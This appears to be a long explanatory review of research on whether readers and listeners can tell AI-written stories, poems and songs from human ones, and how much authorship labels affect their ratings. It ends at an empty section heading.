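Some commentators blamed the prizes instead, arguing that they reward postcolonial fiction so formulaic that a chatbot could generate it. Kejera, who was on the Commonwealth shortlist in 2020, reread every winner since 2012 to test this claim (*Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, 2026). The stories shared some habits, such as reflective characters and fragmented structure, but Kejera concluded that they could hardly be called formulaic, since they included a story told backwards, one in which a bird becomes a woman, and a futuristic dystopia.

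The choice of whom to check can also be unfair. Many of the writers accused in 2026 are Black, and the Caine Prize's chair, Ellah Wakatama, calls the scrutiny racist. Even a detector with the same error rate for everyone would harm Black writers more if people checked their stories more often.

### Prizes that allow AI

Japan's Hoshi Award, a prize for short science fiction, allows entrants to use AI. The results of such a contest can be hard to interpret. In an invented example, a quarter of the entries are partly AI-made and three of the four winners used AI, but one of those three used it only to name a fictional disease.

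Three of the four winners used AI if we count a story with one invented name from a chatbot, though that story is hardly AI-made. If AI made no difference to an entry's chances, three or more of the four winners would have used it only about 5% of the time. Without that story the count is two, and two or more would happen by chance about 26% of the time. How strongly the result suggests that AI helped therefore depends on how one classifies the story with that name.

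France's Prix Pascal is reserved for books written with AI, so winning it can't show how such books compare with human ones.

### What can a win show?

A jury's choice of five stories from 7,800 doesn't show what the other 7,795 were like. Even if machine stories were dull on average, one could still win, because only the best entry has to succeed. Experiments that take whatever a model writes measure its typical output, so a prize win wouldn't contradict their finding that machine stories tend to have predictable endings.

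What a win shows about machine-made stories also depends on how many were entered. Suppose a machine wrote one of the five winners. If machines wrote 5% of the entries, or 390 stories, their success rate would be one in 390, compared with about one in 1,850 for people. That would suggest that machine stories do almost five times as well as human ones. If machines wrote half the entries, their rate would be one in 3,900, compared with one in 975 for people, which would suggest that machine stories do only a quarter as well. No one has published a count of machine-made entries for any of the three disputed contests.

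We also usually don't know how much of the work a person did. A winner who "used AI" may have submitted a chatbot's first draft, chosen the best of 50 drafts and spent a week rewriting it, or only asked for the name of a disease. We learn almost nothing about machine storytelling from the last case, and we may learn more about the writer's taste than about machine storytelling from the second.

The way juries work could favour some kinds of machine writing. Kejera points out that volunteers often read hundreds of entries quickly, so they prefer stories that make their subject clear in the first two paragraphs. Ozeki likewise said that a short story's strength "must be established quickly". Chatbots write fluently from the first sentence and tend to state their themes, which might help their stories get past a hurried first reader, although nobody has tested this.

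Readers disagreed sharply about the quality of the disputed stories, whoever wrote them. Doughty was moved by a story whose metaphors other readers found ridiculous. A jury gave "The Blue Fighter" a major prize, while Vara called it "bad--maudlin and full of tired tropes", as quoted in allAfrica's *Zimbabwe* (2026). Vara had Pangram's result when she published that opinion, and the jury had chosen the story without running any AI check, so suspicion of AI use may explain part of the difference.

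## Can machine-written poems and lyrics carry meaning?

Much of the mockery of Jamir Nazir's prize-winning story focused on single images, such as a laugh "bright as zinc". A story can still work with a few images that make no sense, because the plot keeps people reading. A poem or song lyric often has no plot, so it depends much more on whether its images mean anything.

### What would count as meaning?

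Nobody can measure meaning directly, but some signs of it can be checked. A reader can tell who is speaking and in what situation, and neither changes without a reason. The images work together, so that each affects how we read the others. And the poem implies things that it doesn't state, which a reader can work out and defend by pointing to the words. This invented verse meets all of these conditions:

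> I pay your phone bill every month  
> and call you when the house is still.  
> It rings upstairs. You say hello,  
> you'll call me back. I'm sure you will.

The verse never mentions a death, but a reader can infer one. The phone is ringing upstairs in a silent house, so the voice that says hello is probably a recorded greeting, and the speaker pays the bill to keep it. Another reader might take the speaker for a parent whose teenager won't come downstairs, which would make the last line sarcastic. That reading is consistent with the phone bill and the ringing, but it fits less well with "the house is still". Both readers can quote lines in support, and both can rule out a third reading in which a lover has moved abroad and taken the phone.

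A second version keeps the metre and the rhyme:

> I pay the silence every month  
> and call you where the stars are still.  
> An echo climbs the stairs of time.  
> You'll bloom again. I'm sure you will.

This sounds at least as poetic, but its images are unrelated, and it could equally be about a death, a divorce, a loss of faith or a bad winter. If the phone in the first version rings "downtown" instead of "upstairs", the reading about the recorded greeting loses its best evidence. Changing "stars" to "waves" in the second version makes no reading more or less plausible.

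To test whether a poem carries meaning, researchers could ask readers separately what is going on in it and which words support their answer, then change a word and ask new readers. If the poem carries meaning, readers should give a few well-supported answers, and some of the changes should alter those answers. Researchers would have to test human poems the same way, since some good ones are deliberately obscure and a determined reader can find support for almost any interpretation.

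### How a model reaches its rhyme

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku can pick candidate rhyme words before it starts a line, even though it writes one word at a time. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the main example. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Its internal activity already represented "rabbit" at the end of the first line. When the Anthropic researchers suppressed that activity, the model ended the second line on words such as "habit" much more often, and the words before the rhyme changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit".

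This evidence came from a few examples and one model that outsiders can't inspect. Maar and colleagues therefore tested 23 openly available models with a simpler method:

1. They collected first lines that end in one sound, such as that of "sick", and others that end in another, such as that of "pain".
2. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, near the end of each line, and averaged them for each group.
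3. They added a multiple of the difference between the two averages at a single point near the end of a new first line.
4. They let the model write the second line and checked its rhyme.

Most models then rhymed with the new sound about as reliably as they normally did with the real one. After a line about a bird's wing, the model Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the team steered it towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

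In another check, the team removed the first line and the last word of the second line, then had the model fill in that word. The model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the middle of the line had been leading up to that rhyme.

But planning a rhyme doesn't require having a meaning to express. "True joy" and "golden light" suit the soaring bird equally well, much as "stars" and "waves" suit the second phone verse.

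### ChatGPT against Shakespeare

At Dartmouth in 2016, the judges spotted every machine sonnet. In 2024, the philosophers Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published a study in which readers did slightly worse than chance at telling machine poems from human ones. According to Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, the researchers chose five fairly short poems by each of ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and avoided the most famous poems. They then asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in each poet's style and kept the first five, regardless of quality.

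According to Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?*, 1,634 people each read ten poems, five by a named poet and five imitations by ChatGPT. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (Marklová, Vinš and colleagues, 2025) reports that these readers could tell which were which only 46.6% of the time. Over some 16,000 judgments, a result 3.4 points below chance is unlikely to be bad luck, so something about the poems probably misled people. In a second experiment, readers rated poems for 14 qualities, including beauty, originality and meaning, and tended to prefer ChatGPT's.

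Porter and Machery's explanation is that the machine poems were easier to understand. They convey one mood or theme plainly, while the human poems reward study that a casual reader has no time for. When participants explained their guesses, they wrote "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems than about the machine ones. About 90% of participants read poetry a few times a year or less, but the more experienced readers guessed no more accurately.

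Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, accepts this explanation but disputes the headline claim that the poems are "indistinguishable". Nearly all of ChatGPT's poems had a regular beat and simple rhymes. Davis therefore proposes a rule that attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas that rhyme in pairs or alternately. The rule correctly classifies 88% of the machine poems and 88% of the human ones. Davis expects that readers who saw five examples of each kind beforehand would score very high.

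That is a good argument that the readers had the wrong idea of what machine verse looked like, but the rule is less useful for detecting machine verse in general. Davis wrote it after studying these poems, and on an anthology of 702 poems it was right 85% of the time, so it would have attributed about a hundred human poems to ChatGPT. It would also miss any free verse written by a model.

Davis also found that some of the supposed imitations copied the poet's own work. One "Chaucer" poem was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing, and one "Dickinson" poem began with a whole stanza by Emily Dickinson. Other lines rhymed at the expense of sense. In another Dickinson imitation, a bird hops along the grass and the speaker "felt the world amass", where "amass" rhymes with "grass" but has no clear meaning.

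The choice of poets probably helped ChatGPT as well. Davis suggests that Robert Frost, Rudyard Kipling or Dorothy Parker, who are easier to enjoy on a first reading, might have done better than T. S. Eliot. Readers also misjudged unsigned poems long before ChatGPT. In the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave students 13 poems without the poets' names, and many students praised sentimental verse and disliked a sonnet by John Donne.

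The ratings are therefore evidence that casual readers liked clear, simple poems, but weak evidence about meaning as defined above, because a poem can seem meaningful just because it states a large theme.

### Newer models and trained readers

Marklová and colleagues ran a similar test in Czech with a much stronger model, GPT-4.5. They cut 16 published poems at a natural break, had the model write another stanza, and used its first attempt. Their 126 readers saw either the poet's next stanza or the model's, and identified the writer correctly 45.8% of the time. They did worst on contemporary poems, at 40.2%, and about as well as chance on nonsense verse.

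Readers also thought the model's stanzas made more sense. For contemporary poems, the machine's stanzas averaged 2.49 and the poets' averaged 1.61, on a five-point scale that apparently runs from 0 to 4. But a stanza from the middle of a poem may depend on what came before it. One of the originals describes luminous jellyfish in a museum, and its anti-war meaning comes partly from the war memorial outside. GPT-4.5 continued this unrhymed poem with a rhyming stanza about two people meeting, which the researchers compare to clichéd romantic verse. A stanza like that is easy to follow on its own, so the format may have favoured the machine.

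Participants were asked what a poem was about for only two extra poems, to check that they were paying attention.

Only nine of the Czech readers had an advanced or professional background in literature. Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026), in *Creating a digital poet*, recruited better-trained judges, 32 humanities students and 18 graduates. Over seven months, the researchers had taught GPT-4 to write Hebrew poetry through prompts modelled on a writing workshop, in which they explained a principle, had the model draft a poem, criticised the draft and asked for a revision. The judges labelled as human 54% of the poems by established poets and 52% of the model's. With six poems per judge, the result is compatible with a true accuracy between 45% and 57%, so these readers can't have been much better than chance.

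The researchers selected which machine poems to use, partly to avoid near-duplicates, and the model had received months of expert criticism. The result shows what GPT-4 can do with a lot of help, and it measures only whether readers can detect machine authorship.

"My Name in a Voice Not Mine", a poem from the book that came out of the project, conveys meaning better than anything Davis quotes from ChatGPT-3.5. In Tohar's English translation, the speaker says "I" for the first time and it sounds like someone else. Every chapter inside the speaker "opened someone else's book", and the speaker's name is like "a call spoken without breath". The speaker could be an immigrant, a young writer or a language model, and a reader can defend each choice from the text, though the missing breath fits the model best. The ending is weaker because it compares doubt to a child "learning to kneel / In order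 to rise", and nothing earlier prepares the reader for the child or the kneeling.

GPT-4 did not learn consistent rhyme and metre in the workshop. Tohar and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word conflicts with the planning that rhyme requires, but the experiments on rhyme planning make this unlikely as a general explanation. Readers also judged that GPT-4.5 rhymed in Czech as well as the human nonsense poets did. GPT-4 may instead have seen too little formal Hebrew verse.

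Machine-written poems also draw on a narrower vocabulary than human ones, a weakness that shows up only across many poems. Biswas, Tabassum and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry*, had three open models imitate 11 human authors, using two of an author's poems as examples each time. Excluding very common words, the 1,513 human poems contained 13,574 different words. Each model wrote about as many poems and used more words in total, but only 5,868 to 8,480 different ones. Phrases the models used often included "gentle breeze", "clock without hands" and "door left ajar".

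The comparison is somewhat unfair because eleven people will use more words than one model. Still, an image that recurs in poems whatever their theme is unlikely to fit any one situation as closely as the phone upstairs does.

### What people hear in machine songs

Song lyrics reach the audience through a voice. *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports the best listening test. The machine-made songs came from Reddit, where users of Suno, a service that generates songs from written instructions, had posted them up to February 2025. The human songs were by independent artists and came from a collection made in 2019, before Suno existed. Each listener heard two randomly matched pairs and two pairs that software had rated as very similar in sound. The analysis covers 308 listeners.

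| Pairs | Correct, among answers that picked one song |
|---|---|
| Random | 53% |
| Random, with lyrics | 53% |
| Similar | 66% |
| Similar, with lyrics | 75% |

The percentages leave out the 43% of answers in which listeners said that both songs were by AI, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell. All of these answers were wrong. If we include them, listeners were right only 34% of the time.

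Similarity probably helps because two songs in the same style differ in fewer ways, so a listener can concentrate on the voice or the recording. But there were only ten similar pairs, and fewer with lyrics, so a few easy pairs could account for much of the 75%. Once the analysis allows for some pairs being easier than others, the advantage of similar pairs has a p-value of 0.10, meaning a difference this large would appear about one time in ten if similarity had no effect.

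Listeners mentioned voices most often in their comments, followed by lyrics. They listened for robotic tone, odd pronunciation and missing breaths, and one took the sound of air hitting the microphone on "the p's and b's" as a sign of a human singer. Listeners attributed lyrics that were "a bit silly" or that "don't make any sense" to AI, and one attributed a song to a person because its rhymes seemed "too complex to be an AI song". Comments about voice, sound and production were linked to correct answers, but the paper doesn't list lyrics among the cues that helped.

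Nonsense is an unreliable sign of machine authorship. Porter and Machery's readers seem to have mistaken human poems for machine-written ones because they found them nonsensical. Some of the machine songs in the Suno study may have had lyrics written by people, because the study included posts that users had marked that way. A listener who called such a song human because its lyrics were well made would have misidentified the song, even though a person wrote the lyrics.

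These results are also dated. Scientific American's *Can AI Music Ever Feel Human?* notes that a more advanced Suno model was available by the time the study came out.

A much more famous number comes from the streaming service Deezer (2025), which commissioned the polling company Ipsos to play three tracks to 9,000 people in eight countries. Deezer announced that 97% "couldn't tell the difference" between AI music and human music. Two of the tracks were by AI. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reports that the third was an excerpt from a 1970 album by the British rock band Juicy Lucy.

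To pass, a person had to be right about all three tracks. Someone who got two right still counted among the 97%, as *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* explains. If everyone had tossed a coin for each track, the chance of passing would have been

½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5%

and 87.5% would have failed. The real pass rate of 3% is well below that, so people were not just guessing. Many of them must have made the same mistake. With only three tracks, one misleading track is enough to cause this. If nearly everyone took Juicy Lucy for a machine, for example, nearly everyone would fail, even if they recognised both AI tracks. The survey is good evidence that people misjudged these three recordings, but it can't give a general detection rate, and it didn't ask about lyrics at all.

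A small quiz suggests that singing helps listeners tell AI-generated songs from human ones. A journalist at *MIT Technology Review* tested colleagues on songs in 12 genres, and their average score was 46%. They were wrong more often than right in a few genres, especially instrumental ones (Longreads' *AI Is Coming for Music Too* (2025)).

### Separating the words from the voice

When people compare a finished human song with a finished machine song, the words, voice, tune and recording all differ at once, so their ratings can be misleading about the words. Suppose that, on a 10-point scale, human words raise a song's rating by one point more than machine words do, but a machine performance raises it by one and a half points more than a human one, perhaps because an independent artist recorded the human song at home. The machine song would then rate half a point higher despite its weaker words.

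| | Human performance | Machine performance |
|---|---|---|
| Human words | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Machine words | 5.0 | 6.5 |

The two songs that mix human and machine work show that the machine's lyrics are a point worse than the human lyrics. An ordinary test leaves those songs out and compares only the human song, at 6.0, with the machine song, at 6.5, so a careless reader would conclude that the machine's lyrics are better.

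*Melody or Machine* (2025) describes the ordinary kind of test. Listeners, mostly students, heard two songs without knowing their sources and chose the one that sounded better overall. They could also judge the lyrics, but this was optional. The results are Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into a score. Songs by the AI service Riffusion scored 1,106, and human songs 1,033. On the usual Elo scale, the expected share of wins is

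1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

which gives Riffusion about 60% of its contests with human songs. That is a clear lead for the sound of its songs, and it tells us almost nothing about their words.

The simplest way to isolate the words is to print them. Readers would see human and machine lyrics in the same typeface, without titles or artists' names. But printing puts some good lyrics at a disadvantage. A chorus that repeats one line four times may look lazy on paper but work well when a singer changes the emphasis each time.

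A same-singer design tests lyrics with their music by having one singer record both sets of words to the same tune and backing. The singer shouldn't know who wrote which, since a singer who knew might put more feeling into one of them. The words would also have to fit the tune equally well, because a lyric written for a melody has an advantage over one adapted to it. Tohar and colleagues seem to have done something similar for poetry, as one person read the poems aloud for their recordings.

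Software can also remove the voice. The system in *AI-Generated Song Detection via Lyrics Transcripts* (2025) transcribes the singing and looks for signs of AI in the text. In its main dataset, however, each song's lyrics and audio were either both machine-made or both human-made. If the transcription software mishears artificial voices more often than human ones, its errors could reveal which songs are machine-made.

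Blind ratings of machine lyrics against human lyrics seem to be very rare, even in 2025 and 2026. The closest example is the evaluation of a songwriting tool in *CoLyricist* (2026). Two outside experts listened to 16 songs while following the score, and rated the lyrics for originality, coherence and overall quality. The vocals were synthesized, which avoided the differences that human singers would have introduced. But people wrote these lyrics in sessions built around an AI assistant, so the ratings can't show how a model's own lyrics compare with a songwriter's.

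## Do machine-made stories and music move people?

A song can move listeners who don't understand its words, and a clear story can fail to move its readers. Researchers who compare the emotional effects of human and machine works therefore need to measure emotion separately from comprehension, and most use questionnaires.

### How do researchers measure emotional effect?

Researchers often measure narrative transportation, a reader's absorption in a story through attention, imagery and feeling. *I, ChatGPT* (Appel, Malecki and colleagues, 2025) used a scale of five statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", which readers rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). But the score doesn't show what the reader felt, and a clever puzzle can absorb people without stirring much emotion.

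Entertainment researchers also separate enjoyment, the pleasure of reading a story ("It was fun for me to read this text"), from appreciation, the sense that it was meaningful ("The text was thought provoking"). A story about a child's funeral might score low on enjoyment and high on appreciation. Appreciation is closer to what people mean when they say a story stays with them, but researchers usually measure it minutes after people finish reading, when they can't yet know what they will remember.

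These scores overlap but aren't interchangeable. In Appel and colleagues' data, transportation correlated at about 0.7 with both enjoyment and appreciation, so it shares about half of its variation with each.

For music, researchers give listeners a checklist of feelings, such as "energetic, lively" or "melancholic, sad", and ask how strongly they felt each one. But people may report what the music expresses instead of what they feel. For example, most listeners recognise a funeral march as sad even when it doesn't make them sad.

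Researchers can track a person's response from second to second by measuring heart rate and sweating, which don't depend on what the person reports. But fear, delight and a sudden loud chord can all make people sweat, so researchers would still have to ask listeners what they were feeling.

### Two hundred stories by students and GPT-3.5

Appel and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to 100 German students and to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. Each prompt requested a story "as entertaining as possible" on a different topic, such as a creative saleswoman, with a title and no more than 400 words. The students had 50 minutes and worked on computers without internet access. In November 2023, 380 online participants each read one of the 200 stories. The questionnaire didn't mention AI until the end.

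| Average score (1 to 7) | Student stories | GPT-3.5 stories |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation | 4.90 | 4.65 |
| Enjoyment | 4.89 | 4.94 |
| Appreciation | 3.59 | 3.59 |
| Novelty | 3.99 | 4.08 |

The students' stories were slightly more absorbing, by 0.25 points, or about 0.21 standard deviations. If we picked one reader from each group at random, the reader of the student's story would be the more absorbed about 56% of the time. This is the only one of the four differences that is statistically significant, and it is barely so (p = 0.042). Even if the two sets of stories were equally good, four comparisons could produce at least one result this strong by chance up to 16% of the time.

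Neither group's stories were rated very thought-provoking, since 3.59 is below the middle of the scale. This is unsurprising for 400-word stories meant to entertain, but it makes the tie on appreciation weak evidence about more ambitious fiction.

To explain the gap, the team counted several kinds of words. ChatGPT used more words for positive emotions, but stories with many such words were not noticeably more or less absorbing. Personal pronouns looked more important. ChatGPT's stories had about 2.55 fewer of them per 100 words, and each additional pronoun per 100 words went with 0.07 points more transportation. Multiplying the two gives

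2.55 × 0.07 = 0.18

or about 70% of the gap of 0.25. The difference was most striking for "I", "me" and "my", which appeared about 11 times in an average student story and less than once in an average ChatGPT story.

Appel and colleagues suggest that pronouns help readers take a character's point of view. But the experiment randomized only which story each reader got, not which pronouns each story used. A story that often uses "I" is probably told in the first person, perhaps with a stronger voice and more direct speech, and any of these could absorb readers. A better test would have ChatGPT write each story twice, once in the first person and once in the third. If the pronouns or the point of view are responsible, one line in the prompt might close the gap.

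Length is another possible cause. The students' stories averaged 406 words, slightly over the limit, and ChatGPT's averaged 318. The paper attributes 0.15 points of the gap to length and reports that this was not significant, but the estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval from −0.33 to 0.64). Almost every student story was longer than almost every ChatGPT story, so it is hard to separate the effect of length from that of the author.

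At the end, readers rated how strongly they suspected that AI had written their story. The ratings were slightly higher for the machine stories, but the difference could be due to chance. Readers who suspected AI authorship had reported being less absorbed in the story and enjoying it less. They had answered those questions before anyone mentioned AI, so some may have suspected AI because they found the story dull.

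### Six stories with true and false labels

Sears and Weisberg (2026) found nearly the opposite in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making*. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT. The researchers told each reader whether a person or an AI had written the story, sometimes falsely.

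This design separates the effect of a story's source from the effect of what readers believe about its source. Comparing machine and human stories under the same label measures the first, and comparing the same stories under different labels measures the second. The ChatGPT stories scored higher on average than the human ones for quality and absorption. Stories also scored higher when readers thought a person had written them, whoever the real author was.

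Readers gave the highest ratings to ChatGPT's stories when they were labelled as human-written, according to a statement by the journal's publisher in The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). We would expect this if the two effects add up, because a human label raised the rating of every story and ChatGPT's stories started from a higher score.

In two further experiments, a total of 905 participants each read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and had to say which one a person had written. In one experiment 52% were right, and in the other about 40%, which is the only figure The Star gives. A result as far below chance as 40% suggests that the stories misled people, as ChatGPT's poems misled Porter and Machery's readers. Familiarity with fiction did not help, but experience with AI systems did.

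Weisberg explains the ratings by saying that AI writing tends to be clearer, more direct and easier to process. According to ABC Color's *Los lectores prefieren historias creadas con IA cuando creen que las escribió* (2026), an agency report, the machine stories also scored higher for clarity.

Psychologists call this ease processing fluency. A review by Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025) finds that people typically rate things more highly when they are easy to process, partly because low effort feels pleasant. But difficulty can raise ratings too, for example when people believe it is a sign of value. This may be one reason trained readers often like a difficult poem or story that general readers dislike.

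Weisberg's explanation is plausible, but the ratings alone can't confirm it, because ChatGPT's stories may also have had better plots or a more comforting tone. Researchers could test it by rewriting the human stories in plainer sentences without changing the events. If ease of reading explains the result, the rewritten stories should be rated about as highly as ChatGPT's.

### Why do the results disagree?

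Improvements in ChatGPT may well explain part of the difference between Appel and colleagues' results and Sears and Weisberg's, since Appel and colleagues used a model that was already old when their paper came out. But news accounts of Sears and Weisberg's study mention only ChatGPT, not which model it ran on. Appel and colleagues also note that more recent comparisons conflict with one another, which steady improvement in the models would not explain by itself.

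In earlier research, Chu and Liu (2024) found that readers were generally more absorbed in human-written stories than in ChatGPT's versions, whether the stories were labelled as written by a human or by AI. They ran three experiments with more than 2,000 participants. They explain in Down To Earth that they had ChatGPT write three stories from descriptions in published studies.

They also measured counterarguing, which the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* defines as "the experience of picking a story apart". Readers usually counterargue more when a story absorbs them less. The machine stories were less absorbing, yet readers didn't challenge them more than the human ones, and in several cases challenged them less. Perhaps those stories were too bland to give readers much to argue with.

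Raffloer and Green (2025), as summarised by Appel and colleagues, found that readers enjoyed AI romance and science fiction stories more than stories by graduate students, but the results for appreciation were less consistent. Genre may therefore matter, since a romance reader who wants a familiar kind of ending may not mind that it is predictable.

The human authors also differed between studies. Appel and colleagues' students were amateurs writing for course credit, but Weisberg's explanation suggests they might not be easier for a machine to beat than experienced writers. Sentences averaged about 14 words in both the students' and ChatGPT's stories, so by this crude measure the students' prose was no harder to read. If the human stories in Sears and Weisberg's study were harder to read, ChatGPT would have had an advantage there that it lacked against the students.

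ChatGPT may also have had help with its plots. 新京报's *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes the three machine stories as AI-generated versions of the three human ones. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports only that the themes were comparable. If the Chinese report is right, ChatGPT started with ideas a person had already developed into a story, while in Appel and colleagues' study it received only a topic.

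An older experiment matched the plots more closely. According to the University of Florida's *AI- or Human-Written Scripts?*, researchers had ChatGPT write a story of about 1,000 words, then made a "human" version by adding metaphors, similes and vivid images to the same storyline. The university's *Scholars Explore Audience Perception of Machine Script Writers, and Streaming Media Psychology* reports that the two versions engaged readers about equally. This suggests that plot may matter more to general readers than rich description. But the experiment used only one story, and a professional novelist might have changed it more effectively.

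The number of stories probably matters most. With only three on each side, one dull human story or one unusually good machine story could decide the result, however many people read it. Appel and colleagues' 200 stories are much better evidence of typical work, but only by students and GPT-3.5. Sears and Weisberg show that ChatGPT can write short stories that absorb readers at least as well as some human ones, but not that it usually does.

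The disagreement is also smaller than the headlines suggest. In the student experiment, whether a human or AI wrote the story changed absorption by 0.21 standard deviations and barely affected enjoyment or appreciation. In experiments by Messingschlager and Appel (2022), just telling people that a human-written story was by AI lowered absorption by about 0.45 standard deviations, at least for stories set in the present.

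### Calm and upbeat music

Researchers can also test whether a piece of music produces the emotion requested. *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri, 2026) reports a study in which 152 online participants listened to four one-minute instrumental clips, two meant to be calming and two upbeat. In each pair, a human producer composed one piece and the AI service Suno generated the other from the same written brief. Suno had one round of generation, with no editing afterwards.

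The listeners judged the human piece more effective 58.9% of the time and the AI piece more effective 33.9% of the time. But they preferred the AI piece 51.2% of the time and the human piece 43.1% of the time. The remaining answers were "neither" or unclear.

These totals combine three groups, who saw correct labels, swapped labels or no labels. The group without labels, apparently 51 people, gives the fairest comparison.

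| Listeners without labels | Calm pair | Upbeat pair |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the AI piece | 69% | 39% |
| Found the AI piece more effective | 51% | 12% |
| Labelled the pieces correctly | 14% | 57% |

About half of these listeners found Suno's calm piece more effective than the human one, so the human advantage in this group comes almost entirely from the upbeat pair. The paper suggests that AI may be better suited to meditation and background music than to energetic music, but this is based on only one human clip and one AI clip of each kind. Another upbeat piece from Suno might have done much better, or another calm one much worse.

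The comparison wasn't neutral either. The human pieces came from Myndstream, a wellness music company where Ray Chaudhuri works, and its head of music wrote the briefs. Suno was therefore compared with a professional composer of this kind of music, which is a harder test than a comparison with an amateur.

Preference and emotional effect differed most in the upbeat pair. Of the 20 listeners who were given no labels and preferred the upbeat AI piece, 13 thought the human piece conveyed the emotion better. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri conclude that preference is a poor substitute for measuring emotional effect. That seems right, even if the exact percentages depend on these four clips.

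However, the effectiveness question was about which piece better *conveyed* the target emotion, and a listener can answer that without feeling anything. The checklist of feelings that people filled in after every clip is better evidence. Listeners reported feeling more "energetic, lively" after the upbeat human piece than after the AI piece, both without labels and with correct ones. With swapped labels, the difference was no longer significant. The calm pieces made people feel about equally "relaxed, peaceful" in all the groups.

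Beliefs about the composer also affected what people heard in the music. One listener who was given swapped labels praised Suno's piece as human and complained that the real human piece "doesn't have nearly as much emotion". Among listeners without labels, 32 of the 34 who preferred the calm AI piece thought a person had composed it. The paper takes this as a sign that they preferred what they believed to be human, but they may instead have assumed that the piece they liked was human.

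The researchers also measured anxiety before and after the session. It fell in 74 people, rose in 50 and stayed the same in 28. Because everyone heard both human and AI music in between, these figures can't show which calms people better. The researchers didn't record heart rate or skin responses during the clips, although they recommend biometric measures for future work. These would be especially useful for the upbeat pair, where they could show whether the human piece excited listeners more or they only thought it sounded more exciting.

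### What about whole novels and lasting effects?

All of these experiments used short works, and most measured responses immediately afterward. A novel has much longer to affect its readers. Readers have spent half a book sharing Elizabeth Bennet's dislike of Darcy by the time she reads his letter. The letter would have much less force in a 400-word story.

Researchers could test novels by giving people an unlabelled book to take home, written either by a machine or by a human author they wouldn't recognise. Readers would fill in the transportation scale every few chapters and report where they stopped if they didn't finish. Everyone would have to be paid the same either way, because paying only those who finished would hide how many people got bored. A month later, the researchers could send readers an unannounced questionnaire about what they remembered, whether they had thought about the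 book since and whether they had recommended it. The answers would be better evidence of a lasting effect than an appreciation score given right after finishing.

Researchers should also give the same person several works by one model. In Appel and colleagues' experiment and in Sears and Weisberg's main one, each participant read a single story, so neither could measure the effect of the repetition that Hamilton and Mimno found. A reader moved by one story about Elias and his lighthouse may find it laughable by the fifth. Songs need a similar test, because people often come to love or tire of a song only after many hearings. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri's listeners judged each piece from a single minute.

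## Does it matter who made the work?

People usually know who wrote a novel or recorded a song before they read or hear it. To measure the effect of that knowledge, researchers compare ratings of the same work under different authorship labels. Sears and Weisberg found that readers rated stories higher under a human label, and most other experiments with fiction have found the same. Critics argued about whether the author should matter long before machines could write stories.

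### Sixteen experiments on one penalty

For *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. In nearly all of them, each participant read one poem or short piece of prose by ChatGPT. The researchers told some participants that an AI had written it and others that a person had, usually "a participant in a prior study". The AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to *Lit bots beware*, from the University of Michigan, where Berg is a professor.

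That drop is modest. In the first experiment, 1,342 people each read one of six poems, and the label's correlation with their ratings was strongest for creativity, at −0.09. Squaring that gives 0.008, so the label accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how creative people found the poems. The same three researchers had reported in *Art-ificial Intelligence* (March 2023) that disclosing AI use had "no meaningful effect" on ratings. The later experiments may have detected a small effect that the earlier ones missed, or readers may have become less forgiving once the novelty of ChatGPT wore off.

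Most of the 16 experiments were attempts to make the penalty grow or shrink. The paper's *Online Appendix* describes them all.

| What the researchers varied | Effect on the penalty |
|---|---|
| First-person or third-person narration | Nothing consistent |
| Poem or prose; happy, sad or neutral | Nothing consistent |
| Human, animal, alien or robot characters | Smaller for aliens in one experiment, but not in the repeat |
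| Asking for a judgement of artistry or of objective quality | None |
| An article beforehand about AI's emotional or intellectual abilities | None |
| A description of the AI as if it were a person, for instance with a name and gender | Larger in one experiment of five |
| Saying that a person had used AI as a tool | About the same penalty as for AI alone |

With this many comparisons, a few will look significant by chance, and the result for aliens is probably one of them.

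The last experiment used stories written by people, so its results can't be explained by the label drawing attention to poor writing by ChatGPT. Its 1,572 participants read winning stories from a *Writer's Digest* competition, dated 2018 to 2022. Telling readers that an AI had written the story lowered its appeal by 0.393 points, and telling them that a person had written it using AI lowered it by 0.390. The second label didn't say how much the AI had contributed, so readers may have assumed that it did most of the writing. Still, a writer who used a chatbot only to name a fictional disease, and disclosed using AI without giving details, might be marked down as much as one who submitted a chatbot's first draft.

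*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* attributes the drop to perceived authenticity. Readers found the same text less authentic under the AI label, and the penalty mostly disappeared after controlling for this. But this explains less than it seems to, because "authentic" can simply mean "made by a person", in which case readers were repeating what the researchers had told them. Readers who have already decided to dislike a story may also rate it lower on every scale. Consistent with this, controlling for perceived effort or emotion also removed the penalty in several of the experiments.

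### Does the genre matter?

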